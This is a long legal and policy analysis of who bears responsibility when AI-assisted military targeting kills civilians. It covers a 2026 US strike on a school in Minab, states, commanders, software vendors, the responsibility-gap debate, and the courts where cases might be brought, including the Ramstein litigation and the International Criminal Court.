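Press accounts can give different impressions of whether the mission found intent. YAC News quotes its conclusion that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", which rejects the idea that a missile had gone astray. But an attacker can mean to hit a building without meaning to hit a school. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, which the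 mission distinguished from mere negligence.

AsiaOne also reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. Both this and the account of an old database entry could be true. The old record might explain why planners thought the building was military, and the intelligence about the commander might explain why they attacked it that morning. Such intelligence can leave little time to confirm where a person is, but it would not have prevented anyone from checking beforehand whether the building was a school.

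Under the law of war, even a precise strike on one building can be indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, and a school in normal use is not one. A defender of the United States could reply that the officers aimed at what they believed was a specific military objective, and that their mistake was a failure to take precautions. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as one of reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

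The accounts differ more over a second American strike the mission examined, which hit a sports complex in Lamerd the same day. AsiaOne says the mission found this attack indiscriminate too, while Rona says it found the attack disproportionate because the weapon chosen scatters fragments over a wide area. CENTCOM had denied in March that it launched any strikes into Lamerd that day.

US officials have said that their operations comply with the law of armed conflict. In June, President Trump said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. That may well be true, but a finding of recklessness does not require a purposeful attack. Human Rights Watch similarly said that the military's preliminary findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The duty to verify a target applies whether the wrong information comes from a person, a database or Maven, so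 the case for a violation does not depend on settling the dispute about AI.

### The Pentagon inquiry and the delayed report

In early March, Reuters reported that an initial military investigation had found that US forces were likely responsible. Trump publicly blamed Iran soon afterwards. The Pentagon has since raised the inquiry to a higher level. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that an independent investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the attack. It also cites CNN's report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

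Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that, according to people involved in the inquiry, US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible for the strike. If so, the military probably had that information when Trump blamed Iran, although this does not show that anyone had told him.

The UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on the strike in late March, less than a month after the attack, whereas in 2022 it had voted against debating Xinjiang at all. But a debate cannot force the United States to hand over its targeting records. According to Shalev, the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

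By 19 June, the Pentagon's inquiry was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Three months later, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

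Some of the delay may have been ordinary, since investigators had to interview people and officials have to remove classified details before publication. But the election is a poor reason to withhold a report that is otherwise ready. Voters had an interest in knowing how the government had used force in their name, and Congress needed the findings to decide whether to restore the civilian-protection staff or restrict the use of Maven.

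The UN mission called on the United States to compensate the victims in full and ensure such attacks do not happen again, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The table shows the last reported status of each step.

| Step | Position |
|---|---|
| Identifying the weapon and the attacker | Done, with several kinds of evidence |
| US acknowledgement | Partial: CENTCOM's commander linked the strike to an American missile in May |
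| Independent findings on the law | Done: the UN mission reported in September |
| Pentagon inquiry | Reported to be in its final stages in June |
| Publication of the Pentagon's findings | Not done as of 15 October, despite demands from Congress |
| Official account of Maven's role | None published; the details come from unnamed officials |
| Discipline or prosecution | None reported |
| Compensation for the families | None reported |
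| Measures against repetition | The UN mission has called for them; no specific reforms reported |

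## Dividing responsibility among states, commanders, operators and vendors

The UN mission's finding about Minab is against the United States. Convicting an American officer over the same strike would require proof of what that officer knew and intended, and a case against the company that built the software would require different proof. A state can be responsible for an attack even if none of its officers is guilty of an international crime and its vendor has broken no rule.

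### States

The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Courts treat many of the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A claimant has to prove that international law attributes the conduct to the state and that it breached one of the state's obligations.

A state's intent matters only if the obligation requires it, as the ban on genocide does. The duty to verify a target does not, so carelessness can make a state responsible. A state can also be responsible for failing to act. The International Law Commission's commentary cites the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did not warn other states. An army that knows its target records are old and does nothing about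 them is arguably in a similar position.

Conduct is easiest to attribute to a state when the person who acted works for it. Soldiers, intelligence agencies and police, including local police, are state organs whatever their rank. Under international law, what the Fargo police did to Angela Lipps is an act of the United States, although under American law she has to sue the city.

A state cannot avoid responsibility for an official's actions by showing that the official broke the rules. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman. When they failed, they took him to a barracks and shot him. An international commission held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position as officers to do it. Likewise, Israel could not avoid responsibility for a 20-second check of a Lavender target by pointing to a directive that required a thorough one.

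Contractors' conduct is harder to attribute to the state. It counts as the state's if the law gives them public powers and they are using those powers at the time, as when a private security firm guards a prison. A vendor that only sells or maintains targeting software has no such powers, but a contractor whose staff decide who goes on a detention list might have them if the law gives the staff that job.

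A state is also responsible for the acts of private people who follow its instructions or are under its direction or control, but this is hard to prove. In the 1980s, the United States funded and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' abuses only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations, which Nicaragua had not proved. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" over an armed group, but it was deciding which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible.

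Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's conduct, so China does not answer for everything that CETC does. This limit hardly matters in Xinjiang, because the police who used the IJOP and detained people were themselves state organs. Attribution to the state is equally easy in Gaza and Minab, where soldiers carried out the attacks.

A state can also be responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act. The help may be as indirect as hosting a relay station for drone signals, as Germany does for the United States. Under Article 16, the assisting state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act would also have to be wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. The commentary also requires that the assisting state intended to facilitate the wrong, a condition that is not in the article itself.

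A government that sends phone data to an ally, knowing that the ally's strikes regularly break the law of war, is probably responsible under the article's wording. But under the commentary, it can reply that it only wanted to help its ally hit fighters. The commentary's reading protects ordinary alliances, since a state can't foresee every misuse of its aid, but it also lets a government keep helping as long as it can name a respectable purpose. The help must have contributed significantly to the wrong, but it need not have been essential. The assisting state owes compensation only for the consequences of its own help.

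### Commanders and operators

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which can try people but not states or companies. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, normally falls short because the person knows only that the consequence might occur.

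A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. An officer who truly believed that the school in Minab was a naval building did not intend to attack a school, however easily they could have checked. The number of dead does not change this. Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the statute almost always defines crimes involving attack decisions by the attacker's conduct, not the result.

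The rule is awkward to apply to software with a known error rate. Suppose a commander knows that one name in ten on a target list is wrong. A single strike then has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the wrong person, so a mistake is possible but not certain. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 65 per cent over ten strikes and 99.5 per cent over 50.

A prosecutor could argue that a commander who orders all 50 strikes knows some will hit civilians. The defence would answer that a court tries particular attacks, and the commander did not know which ones were mistakes. It could add that every commander in a long war knows some intelligence is wrong. The defence would find this harder to argue for a commander who weakened the checks after staff had measured the error rate.

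Other courts have used a lower standard than the ICC's. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal required prosecutors to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. The judgment, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, also required them to show, in cases of doubt, that no reasonable person could have believed the victims were combatants. Under that standard, a reviewer who ignored an obvious sign that a target was a civilian would be much easier to convict.

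Lawyers dispute how far the tribunal's rulings support a general rule that recklessness is enough. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) examines the tribunal's decisions on detainee abuse separately from those on targeting, which makes sense because beating a prisoner is always unlawful, while an attack that kills civilians may be lawful.

Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) develops this objection in discussing an American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan. Commanders often know that an attack on a lawful target will also kill nearby civilians. If recklessness counted as intent, a prosecutor could charge all these commanders with deliberately attacking civilians, and no court would need to ask whether the deaths were excessive under the law of war's proportionality rule.

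Courts could avoid that problem with a narrower rule that treats recklessness as criminal only when it concerns the person being targeted. The rule would cover a commander who bombs a house without caring whether the man he is targeting inside is a fighter. If a commander bombs an arms depot next to a family's house, the family is not his target, so courts would judge the risk to them under the proportionality rule.

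In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo argues that a recklessness standard would better cover someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. But she thinks most people working with these systems would fall outside even this standard, because the technology changes what they perceive. Automation bias makes mistakes more likely, and it may also keep an analyst from noticing the risk. An analyst who does not notice a risk cannot knowingly take it, which makes a conviction less likely.

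*The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) concludes that commanders need to understand AI targeting systems better and take enough time to verify the targets they generate. Better training would probably save lives. It would also make commanders easier to prosecute, because they could no longer say they did not know how often the software was wrong.

### Command responsibility

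Article 28 of the Rome Statute has a lower standard for military commanders. A prosecutor must prove that:

- the accused had effective command or authority over the forces, and control of them;
- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it;
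- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to report it for investigation.

Civilian superiors, such as ministers, get more protection because the prosecutor has to show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander who "should have known" about his subordinates' crimes can be liable only if they committed one. A commander who never asked how reliable his software was may therefore escape liability. If the analyst honestly believed that the target was a fighter, there was probably no crime, and a prosecutor cannot put the software in the analyst's place because a program cannot commit a crime. Article 28 therefore works better against a commander who tolerates deliberate abuse than against one who runs a careless system staffed by honest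 people.

Operators can use an order as a defence only if they had a legal duty to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to bomb a clinic full of patients would be manifestly unlawful, but an order to accept the software's list after a brief check might not be, in which case the inquiry would move up to whoever gave the order.

### Vendors

The ICC can try a company's executives or engineers but not the company itself. The usual charge would be aiding and abetting, and the main dispute is whether the helper must share the purpose of the crime or only know about it. The Yugoslavia tribunal generally asked whether helpers knew their acts would assist the crime. The Rome Statute covers someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, including by providing the means.

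The difference between knowledge and purpose could decide most cases against vendors, who usually want money and seldom care about the crime. Suppose an engineer learns that a police force is using her software to select people for torture, and she keeps updating it because the contract is profitable. She is guilty if the law requires only knowledge, but not if it requires purpose and purpose means wanting the torture to happen. A court might read purpose less strictly and infer that she intended to facilitate the torture because she kept updating the software after she knew. American judges have faced the same dispute in civil law, including in Cisco v. Doe, the suit over a Chinese police network.

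Supporters of a knowledge test focus on the harm, since a torturer benefits just as much from an indifferent supplier as from one who approves. In 1946 a British military court convicted two men who had supplied poison gas to concentration camps, and the central question was whether they knew it was for killing people. Supporters of a purpose test worry about ordinary suppliers, because a cloud host with thousands of government customers may know in general terms that some of them commit abuses. But a knowledge test would not necessarily make that host liable if prosecutors had to prove that it knew of a particular crime and contributed substantially to it.

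The statute also has a route to liability that requires only knowledge. A person is liable for intentionally contributing to a crime by a group "acting with a common purpose" if they know the group intends to commit it. This could cover a supplier to a unit that was deliberately attacking civilians, but it wouldn't cover a supplier to an army that was killing civilians by mistake, because that army has no common criminal purpose.

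Companies have responsibilities beyond criminal law. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take more care than usual in conflicts. These principles are not binding by themselves, but investors and regulators can use them to judge vendors.

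### An invented strike

Northland, a hypothetical country, is at war. Its air force bombs a building that turns out to be a clinic, killing 14 people inside.

Northland's target database still lists the building as an arms depot, which it was four years ago. A private vendor's model ranked it near the top of that day's list because data from Eastland, an ally, showed that the phones of two suspected fighters had been there. The two men were there as patients. A reviewer had two minutes for each target and did not open a recent satellite image that showed ambulances outside.

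The commander had set the two-minute limit after an audit found that 5 per cent of the database was out of date. The vendor's engineer had removed an on-screen warning about old records because the air force found it distracting. Eastland knew Northland had mistakenly hit civilian buildings before. Everyone involved believed the building was a depot.

| Party | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
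| Northland | State responsibility for its organs | Responsible, because its forces could feasibly have checked the image |
| Reviewer | Intent and knowledge | Not guilty, because he thought it was a depot |
| Commander, for his own orders | Intent and knowledge | Probably not guilty, because he knew of a risk and not that this attack would hit a clinic |
| Commander, for the reviewer's act | Command responsibility | Not guilty, because the reviewer committed no crime |
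| Engineer | Aiding and abetting | Not guilty, because there was no crime to assist |
| Vendor | ICC jurisdiction | The court cannot try a company |
| Eastland | Knowing assistance | Probably not responsible, because it did not know the circumstances that made this attack unlawful |

Northland's best defence is that its staff had only two minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. Northland would struggle to show that the limit was necessary, because a depot that had supposedly stood in one place for four years was not an urgent target.

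If the reviewer had been a contractor, Northland would probably still be responsible, because he was working on its instructions. If Eastland had lent Northland an analyst who worked solely under Northland's authority and control, the analyst's acts would count as Northland's alone.

If the reviewer instead opens the image, recognises the clinic and approves the strike anyway to meet a daily quota, he has intentionally directed an attack against civilians, which is a war crime. The commander is also liable if he should have known that reviewers were doing this and took no reasonable steps to stop it. If the engineer knew as well, her guilt depends on how the dispute about purpose is resolved. Eastland can be responsible whether or not the reviewer is guilty, because helping with a breach by Northland is enough. If Eastland kept sending data after learning that reviewers were approving strikes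 on clinics they had recognised, it would probably be responsible under the wording of Article 16, but might still avoid responsibility under the commentary.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than how crimes are defined. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines would undermine the usual way of deciding who is to blame.

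1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his own house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
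4. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap.

His examples are mostly civilian. In one, a lift that learns from traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built a sound system and could not have foreseen this particular delay.

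Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the buyer of the risk, or if the machine had learned to make choices they could not predict. Blaming the commander becomes less fair the more freely the machine chooses its targets, and punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

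He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for some time. But he added that a version of it arises when people rely on AI for crucial information, as a fighter pilot does when a display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. An analyst who relies on Lavender or Maven is in much the same position.

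The argument does not fit the clinic strike well. The database contained an old record, not something it had learned, and people chose the two-minute limit and removed the warning. Only the ranking model might have been unpredictable, and Northland did not need to predict its output to check a building. The argument also has little bearing on the IJOP's known rules. Matthias himself distinguished neural networks, whose stored information nobody can read directly, from systems built on explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct. A rule that flags a driver for using someone else's car is explicit in this sense.

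Where software does learn, the third step is weaker than it looks, because a commander who can't predict which names a model will get wrong may still know that it gets about one in ten wrong. He also controls whether to use the model, where to set the threshold and how much checking to require. Matthias is right that this is less control than a person has over a hammer, but it is enough to justify blaming someone who knew the error rate and cut the checks.

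The argument that nobody is responsible is stronger when everyone has been careful. Suppose the model passed realistic tests, the records were current, and a reviewer with plenty of time found independent evidence that was also misleading. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the deaths. But careful people also make mistakes in war without AI, and Sparrow accepted that such accidents happen. He objected to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. His objection would apply to decision-support systems only if most of their errors happened despite this much care, and the Lavender and Minab cases do not fit that description.

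### Who should answer when nobody is guilty

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that commanders should answer for deploying a system they cannot predict, as they do for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow considered this and objected that it treats a weapon that chooses its own targets like one that is merely inaccurate. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. The bereaved would then know who was responsible, and the person accepting responsibility would have a good reason to ask about testing first. This arrangement could support dismissal or a public apology, but no fair criminal court would imprison someone just because they had volunteered to take responsibility.

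Responsibility can also be shared. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to share it. In the clinic case, the database staff, the reviewer and the commander each made a different mistake, and Northland could discipline each of them for their own mistake.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. On his account, anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. He gives the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but the parents are entitled to an explanation, and it would be callous to tell them that the accident had nothing to do with him. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all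 owe an explanation when an AI system causes harm.

Under Kiener's account, victims' families have a claim to the truth even if nobody is guilty. CENTCOM has not granted the family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi such a claim. However, an explanation is not a punishment, and when dozens of people owe one, each can shift responsibility to the others.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. Kiener's proposal addresses moral accountability but leaves open who, if anyone, is culpable. If a senior officer accepts responsibility before deployment for whatever harm a system causes, this might improve active responsibility, because the officer then has a personal interest in preventing mistakes.

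Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) is mainly about compensation and state responsibility. Crootof notes that courts have convicted people of serious violations of the law of war only if they acted intentionally or recklessly, but an autonomous weapon may cause harm that looks like a war crime without anyone having done either. She proposes treating serious violations as "war torts", by analogy with torts, which are civil wrongs for which the wrongdoer has to pay. The state would then be responsible even if no individual is guilty.

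The idea also suits decision-support systems. Northland would owe compensation for the clinic without the families having to prove what the reviewer was thinking. The ordinary rules already make Northland responsible even if no individual is guilty, so the main gain would be a recognised claim to payment. The families should be paid, but compensation should not replace discipline or prosecution, because rich states might treat the payments as a running cost and the officers who set the two-minute limit might lose nothing.

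The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry, that the wrong person will take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation and its designers. Northland's reviewer is an obvious candidate. He made the last mistake and his name is on the approval, but he did not build the database, remove the warning or set the time limit.

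Sparrow saw a related danger that an army might punish commanding officers for things they could not control. A lawsuit can counter this by also holding those higher up responsible for the mistake. Jason Killinger, for example, sued an officer and then added the city of Reno, which had not trained the officer, to the suit. An investigator who asks only who operated the system will tend to miss the people with the most power to prevent the next mistake.

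### A gap in concepts or in evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible when something goes wrong. This could mean nobody was responsible, or only that whoever was responsible can't be identified.

Human Rights Watch's 2026 briefing lists several reasons why users may be unable to understand a system's output. Some are technical, such as a model whose reasoning can't be read or components that interact in unexpected ways. Others are missing information about the data, military secrecy, trade secrets, poor documentation, and a lack of time or training. An army can keep records and give its reviewers more time, even though researchers may not be able to make every neural network's reasoning understandable. The briefing also cites Calvet-Martínez and Farrés-Jiménez's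 (2026) argument that the speed and volume of recommendations can overwhelm operators and encourage them to do whatever is quickest. An army can reduce this pressure by approving fewer targets a day.

For decision-support systems, most of the gap seems to come from missing evidence and a lack of will. But criminal law also has a gap, because the ICC's rules mostly do not cover careless killing. This gap existed before AI, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade illustrates. AI makes it matter more, because an army can make careless mistakes faster and its analysts may be less aware of the risks they are taking. States could narrow it by criminalizing reckless attacks in their own law or by punishing negligence through military discipline.

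Evidence would still be the first obstacle. In one version of the clinic strike, the reviewer never opened the satellite image and is innocent of a war crime. In the other, he opened it, saw the ambulances and approved the attack. The damage at the site looks the same in both versions. A log showing whether he opened the file could determine whether the strike leads to a claim against Northland alone or a criminal case against several people.

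## Bringing states and officials before courts

As far as is publicly known, no court has convicted an official over the use of an AI targeting system. Nobody has reported a prosecution over the strikes in Minab or al-Qaim, and the International Criminal Court's public summary of its arrest warrants over Gaza does not mention software. The rules on intent partly explain this, but most courts could not hear such a case at all. In theory, six kinds of forum could hear a case about an attack.

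| Forum | Who can start a case | What they must show | Main barriers | The most it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military justice | Commanders or military prosecutors | A breach of military law, which can include negligence | The army judges its own people | Prison or dismissal |
| Civil suit in the attacking state | Victims or relatives | A wrong for which that state accepts claims | Immunity, state secrets | Damages or a declaration |
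| Civil suit in an assisting state | Victims or relatives | A breach of the assisting state's own duties | Judges' deference on foreign policy | An order to that government, or damages |
| Prosecution abroad | Prosecutors, often after victims complain | One person's guilt | Immunity, absent suspects, political pressure | Prison |
| International Criminal Court (ICC) | Its prosecutor | One person's guilt, normally with intent and knowledge | Jurisdiction, non-cooperation, sanctions | Prison and reparations |
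| International Court of Justice (ICJ) | States only | A state's breach of international law | Consent to jurisdiction, weak enforcement | A binding order and reparation |

### Military justice

Military courts are the best place to punish carelessness. Negligent dereliction of duty is an offence under US military law, so a prosecutor could charge an officer who failed to check an old target record, even without proof that he knew the record was wrong. But victims' families cannot bring charges, and the people who can belong to the military that made the mistake.

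Armies have usually chosen penalties lighter than criminal charges. The US military disciplined 16 people over its 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital but criminally charged none. It disciplined nobody over an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including seven children. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza in April 2024, the Israeli military dismissed two officers within days. Dismissal may stop an officer from repeating the mistake, but it doesn't give the victims' families a right to see the targeting file.

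### Suing the state that attacked

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress has consented to many ordinary negligence claims, but not to those arising from wartime combat or from events in a foreign country. Israeli law also bars claims over combat, along with most claims by residents of Gaza, which Israel classifies as enemy territory.

American judges also leave some decisions to the president and Congress. In August 2012, a US drone strike killed Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber in the Yemeni village of Khashamer. Their relatives sued in Washington, but in 2017 an appeals court dismissed the case because it would have required judges to second-guess the government's decision to attack.

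A claimant who gets past these barriers may still be denied the evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, the US government can withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss a case that cannot continue without it. The information may stay privileged even after it is widely known. In 2022, the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that it had. Al-Rawi's family could face the same problem, since the Pentagon would not have to hand over the logs just because a military official had discussed Maven in an interview.

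State immunity generally protects governments from civil claims in other countries' courts. In 2012, the ICJ held in a case between Germany and Italy that this immunity applies even to claims over war crimes. But a government can't claim this immunity in its own courts, so victims' relatives can sue an assisting state in its domestic courts.

### The Ramstein case

The bin Ali Jaber family did this in Germany, which hosts the US air base at Ramstein. According to Frau and Brunner's *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), the US Air Force told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that it was setting up a satellite relay station there, which would also help control armed drones abroad. Germany raised no objection. The Berlin human rights group ECCHR said in a 2025 statement, *No responsibility, no consequences*, that the United States could not control its drones over Yemen in real time without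 the data that pass through Ramstein.

The case was about drones, not AI, but targeting software also needs data links and servers, some of which may be in an allied country.

In 2014, the relatives asked the administrative court in Cologne to make Germany stop the use of the Ramstein base for strikes in Yemen. They lost the following year, but in March 2019 the higher court in Münster partly reversed that decision. It ordered Germany to take appropriate measures to ensure that the United States used the base for such strikes only in accordance with international law, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). The extracts in ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* show that the judges did not require Germany to prohibit the flights.

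The Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling in 2020, reasoning that Germany's diplomatic efforts had been sufficient. Two of the relatives, Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber, then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 15 July 2025.

The court held that Germany has a general duty to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even abroad. Individuals cannot sue over this duty, but it becomes a specific duty to protect them if two conditions are met (quoted in English by Newsday).

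1. There must be a "sufficient connection" to German state authority. Germany must have made a specific contribution of some weight.
2. There must be "a serious danger of systematic violation" of the international rules that protect life. Past violations count as evidence but are not enough by themselves. The claimant can also rely on rulings by international courts and reports by human rights groups.

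The person at risk need not be German or live in Germany.

The relatives lost on the second condition, and accounts differ on whether the court found the first was met. Frau and Brunner say that the court accepted the relay station as a sufficient connection, while osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that it did not decide whether Germany was responsible at all.

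On the second condition, the judges had to give considerable weight to the German government's view of the law if it was defensible. The dispute was partly about who counted as a fighter in Yemen and how much civilian harm the law allowed. The court found the American interpretation defensible and the drone strikes consistent with it. According to heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling*, the court also held that high civilian casualties alone do not prove systematic violations.

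This makes it hard to win against a government that wants to keep a powerful ally, because the government needs only a defensible reading of the law, not necessarily the best one. But the test could suit a claim about targeting software better than one about a single drone strike. Software applies the same threshold to thousands of people, and an army may set one rule for how long analysts check each result. Unlike a single mistaken strike, a leaked order requiring a 20-second check would be evidence of a systematic practice.

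Even a win would have had limited effect, because a German court cannot give orders to the US Air Force. The court could have told the German government to press the United States harder or restrict the use of the base.

In February 2026, the court relied on the Ramstein ruling when it refused to hear a complaint about German approvals of arms exports to Israel. Frau and Brunner were surprised that the court mentioned Germany's reliability as an ally, since Israel is not in NATO and has no alliance treaty with Germany. The relatives asked where else they could turn for justice. Andreas Schüller of ECCHR says the Ramstein ruling leaves open the possibility of future cases.

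### Prosecution in another country

Under universal jurisdiction, a country can try certain grave crimes regardless of where they took place or the nationality of the people involved. In 2022, a court in Koblenz, Germany, sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes against humanity at a detention centre in Damascus. Raslan had moved to Germany, and so had survivors who could testify against him.

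It would be much harder to prosecute an analyst who approved targets from a screen. Survivors of an air strike never saw the analyst, and the army holds the records. The analyst can also avoid arrest by staying in their home country.

Serving presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have personal immunity from prosecution in foreign national courts, even for war crimes, but lose it when they leave office. Other officials may claim immunity for what they did in their official role. German courts reject that claim for war crimes, but governments disagree about how far this exception goes.

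Governments can also pressure the country that opens a case. Belgium once had one of the broadest universal jurisdiction laws, and people used it to file complaints against American leaders. In 2003, the United States threatened to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels, and Belgium narrowed the law.

### The International Criminal Court and Gaza

The ICC can normally act only if the crime took place on a member's territory or the suspect is a member's national. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to it, and a non-member can accept its jurisdiction by declaration. In a decision on a Libyan suspect, the ICC (2026) explained that national courts have priority, so judges also ask whether a country is already genuinely dealing with the same conduct.

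The United States, Israel, China, Iran, Iraq and Somalia are not members of the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over the Minab strike, but that would expose its own officials to prosecution. The Security Council could also refer the strike to the court, but the United States could veto the referral. The court has jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because it treats Palestine as a member.

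On 21 November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, who had been defence minister until earlier that month. The warrants are secret, but IsraelInfo's *Почти невыездной премьер* describes the court's public summary. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men were responsible for the war crime of using starvation as a method of warfare and for the crimes against humanity of murder, persecution and other inhumane acts. Israel denies the allegations. The judges also issued a warrant for Mohammed Deif, the commander of Hamas's military wing, and ended his case after Hamas confirmed his death.

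Most of the allegations against the two Israelis concern food, water, medicine, fuel and electricity, which a government can cut off without software. The judges also found that the two men could have prevented two attacks on civilians. The army may have used targeting software in those attacks, but the public summary doesn't mention it. AI is therefore not part of the publicly known case, although the secret evidence could include it.

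The next step is for judges to confirm the charges. *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, the deputy prosecutors, who had run the office since May 2025, showed no sign of requesting confirmation. The article argues that a hearing would be the best reply to claims that the warrants lack evidence. The court can confirm charges in a suspect's absence, as it did in 2025 for the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony, but it cannot hold a trial without the defendant.

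The ICC's jurisdiction is also in dispute. Legal Theory Blog's *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (2026) summarises an argument that Palestine's statehood was unconfirmed when it joined the court in 2015, and that its government had no authority in Gaza at the time. Israel also relies on the Oslo Accords, its 1990s agreements with the Palestinians. In April 2025, the ICC's appeals judges held that the lower chamber was wrong to dismiss that argument as premature.

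The International Criminal Court has no police force, so it depends on its members to arrest suspects. Hungary, then a member, hosted Netanyahu in April 2025 without arresting him. Justice in Conflict's *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026) recounts that his aircraft crossed the airspace of several members on the way to Washington in July 2026, and discusses whether those states had a duty to act.

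### Sanctions on the court

On 9 October 2026, the United States extended its sanctions to the ICC itself, having already sanctioned more than a dozen of the court's judges and prosecutors. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the order blocks the court's assets under US control and restricts its transactions with Americans. A temporary licence allows, for 180 days until early April 2027, business needed to keep the court running.

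Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States had never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC) and that "either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The court answers that it can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. A country can likewise try foreigners for crimes committed on its own territory, so the court's position is not as unusual as Rubio suggests. Keshkentii and Plesser reject the court's reasoning on Palestine but still consider the sanctions incompatible with judicial independence.

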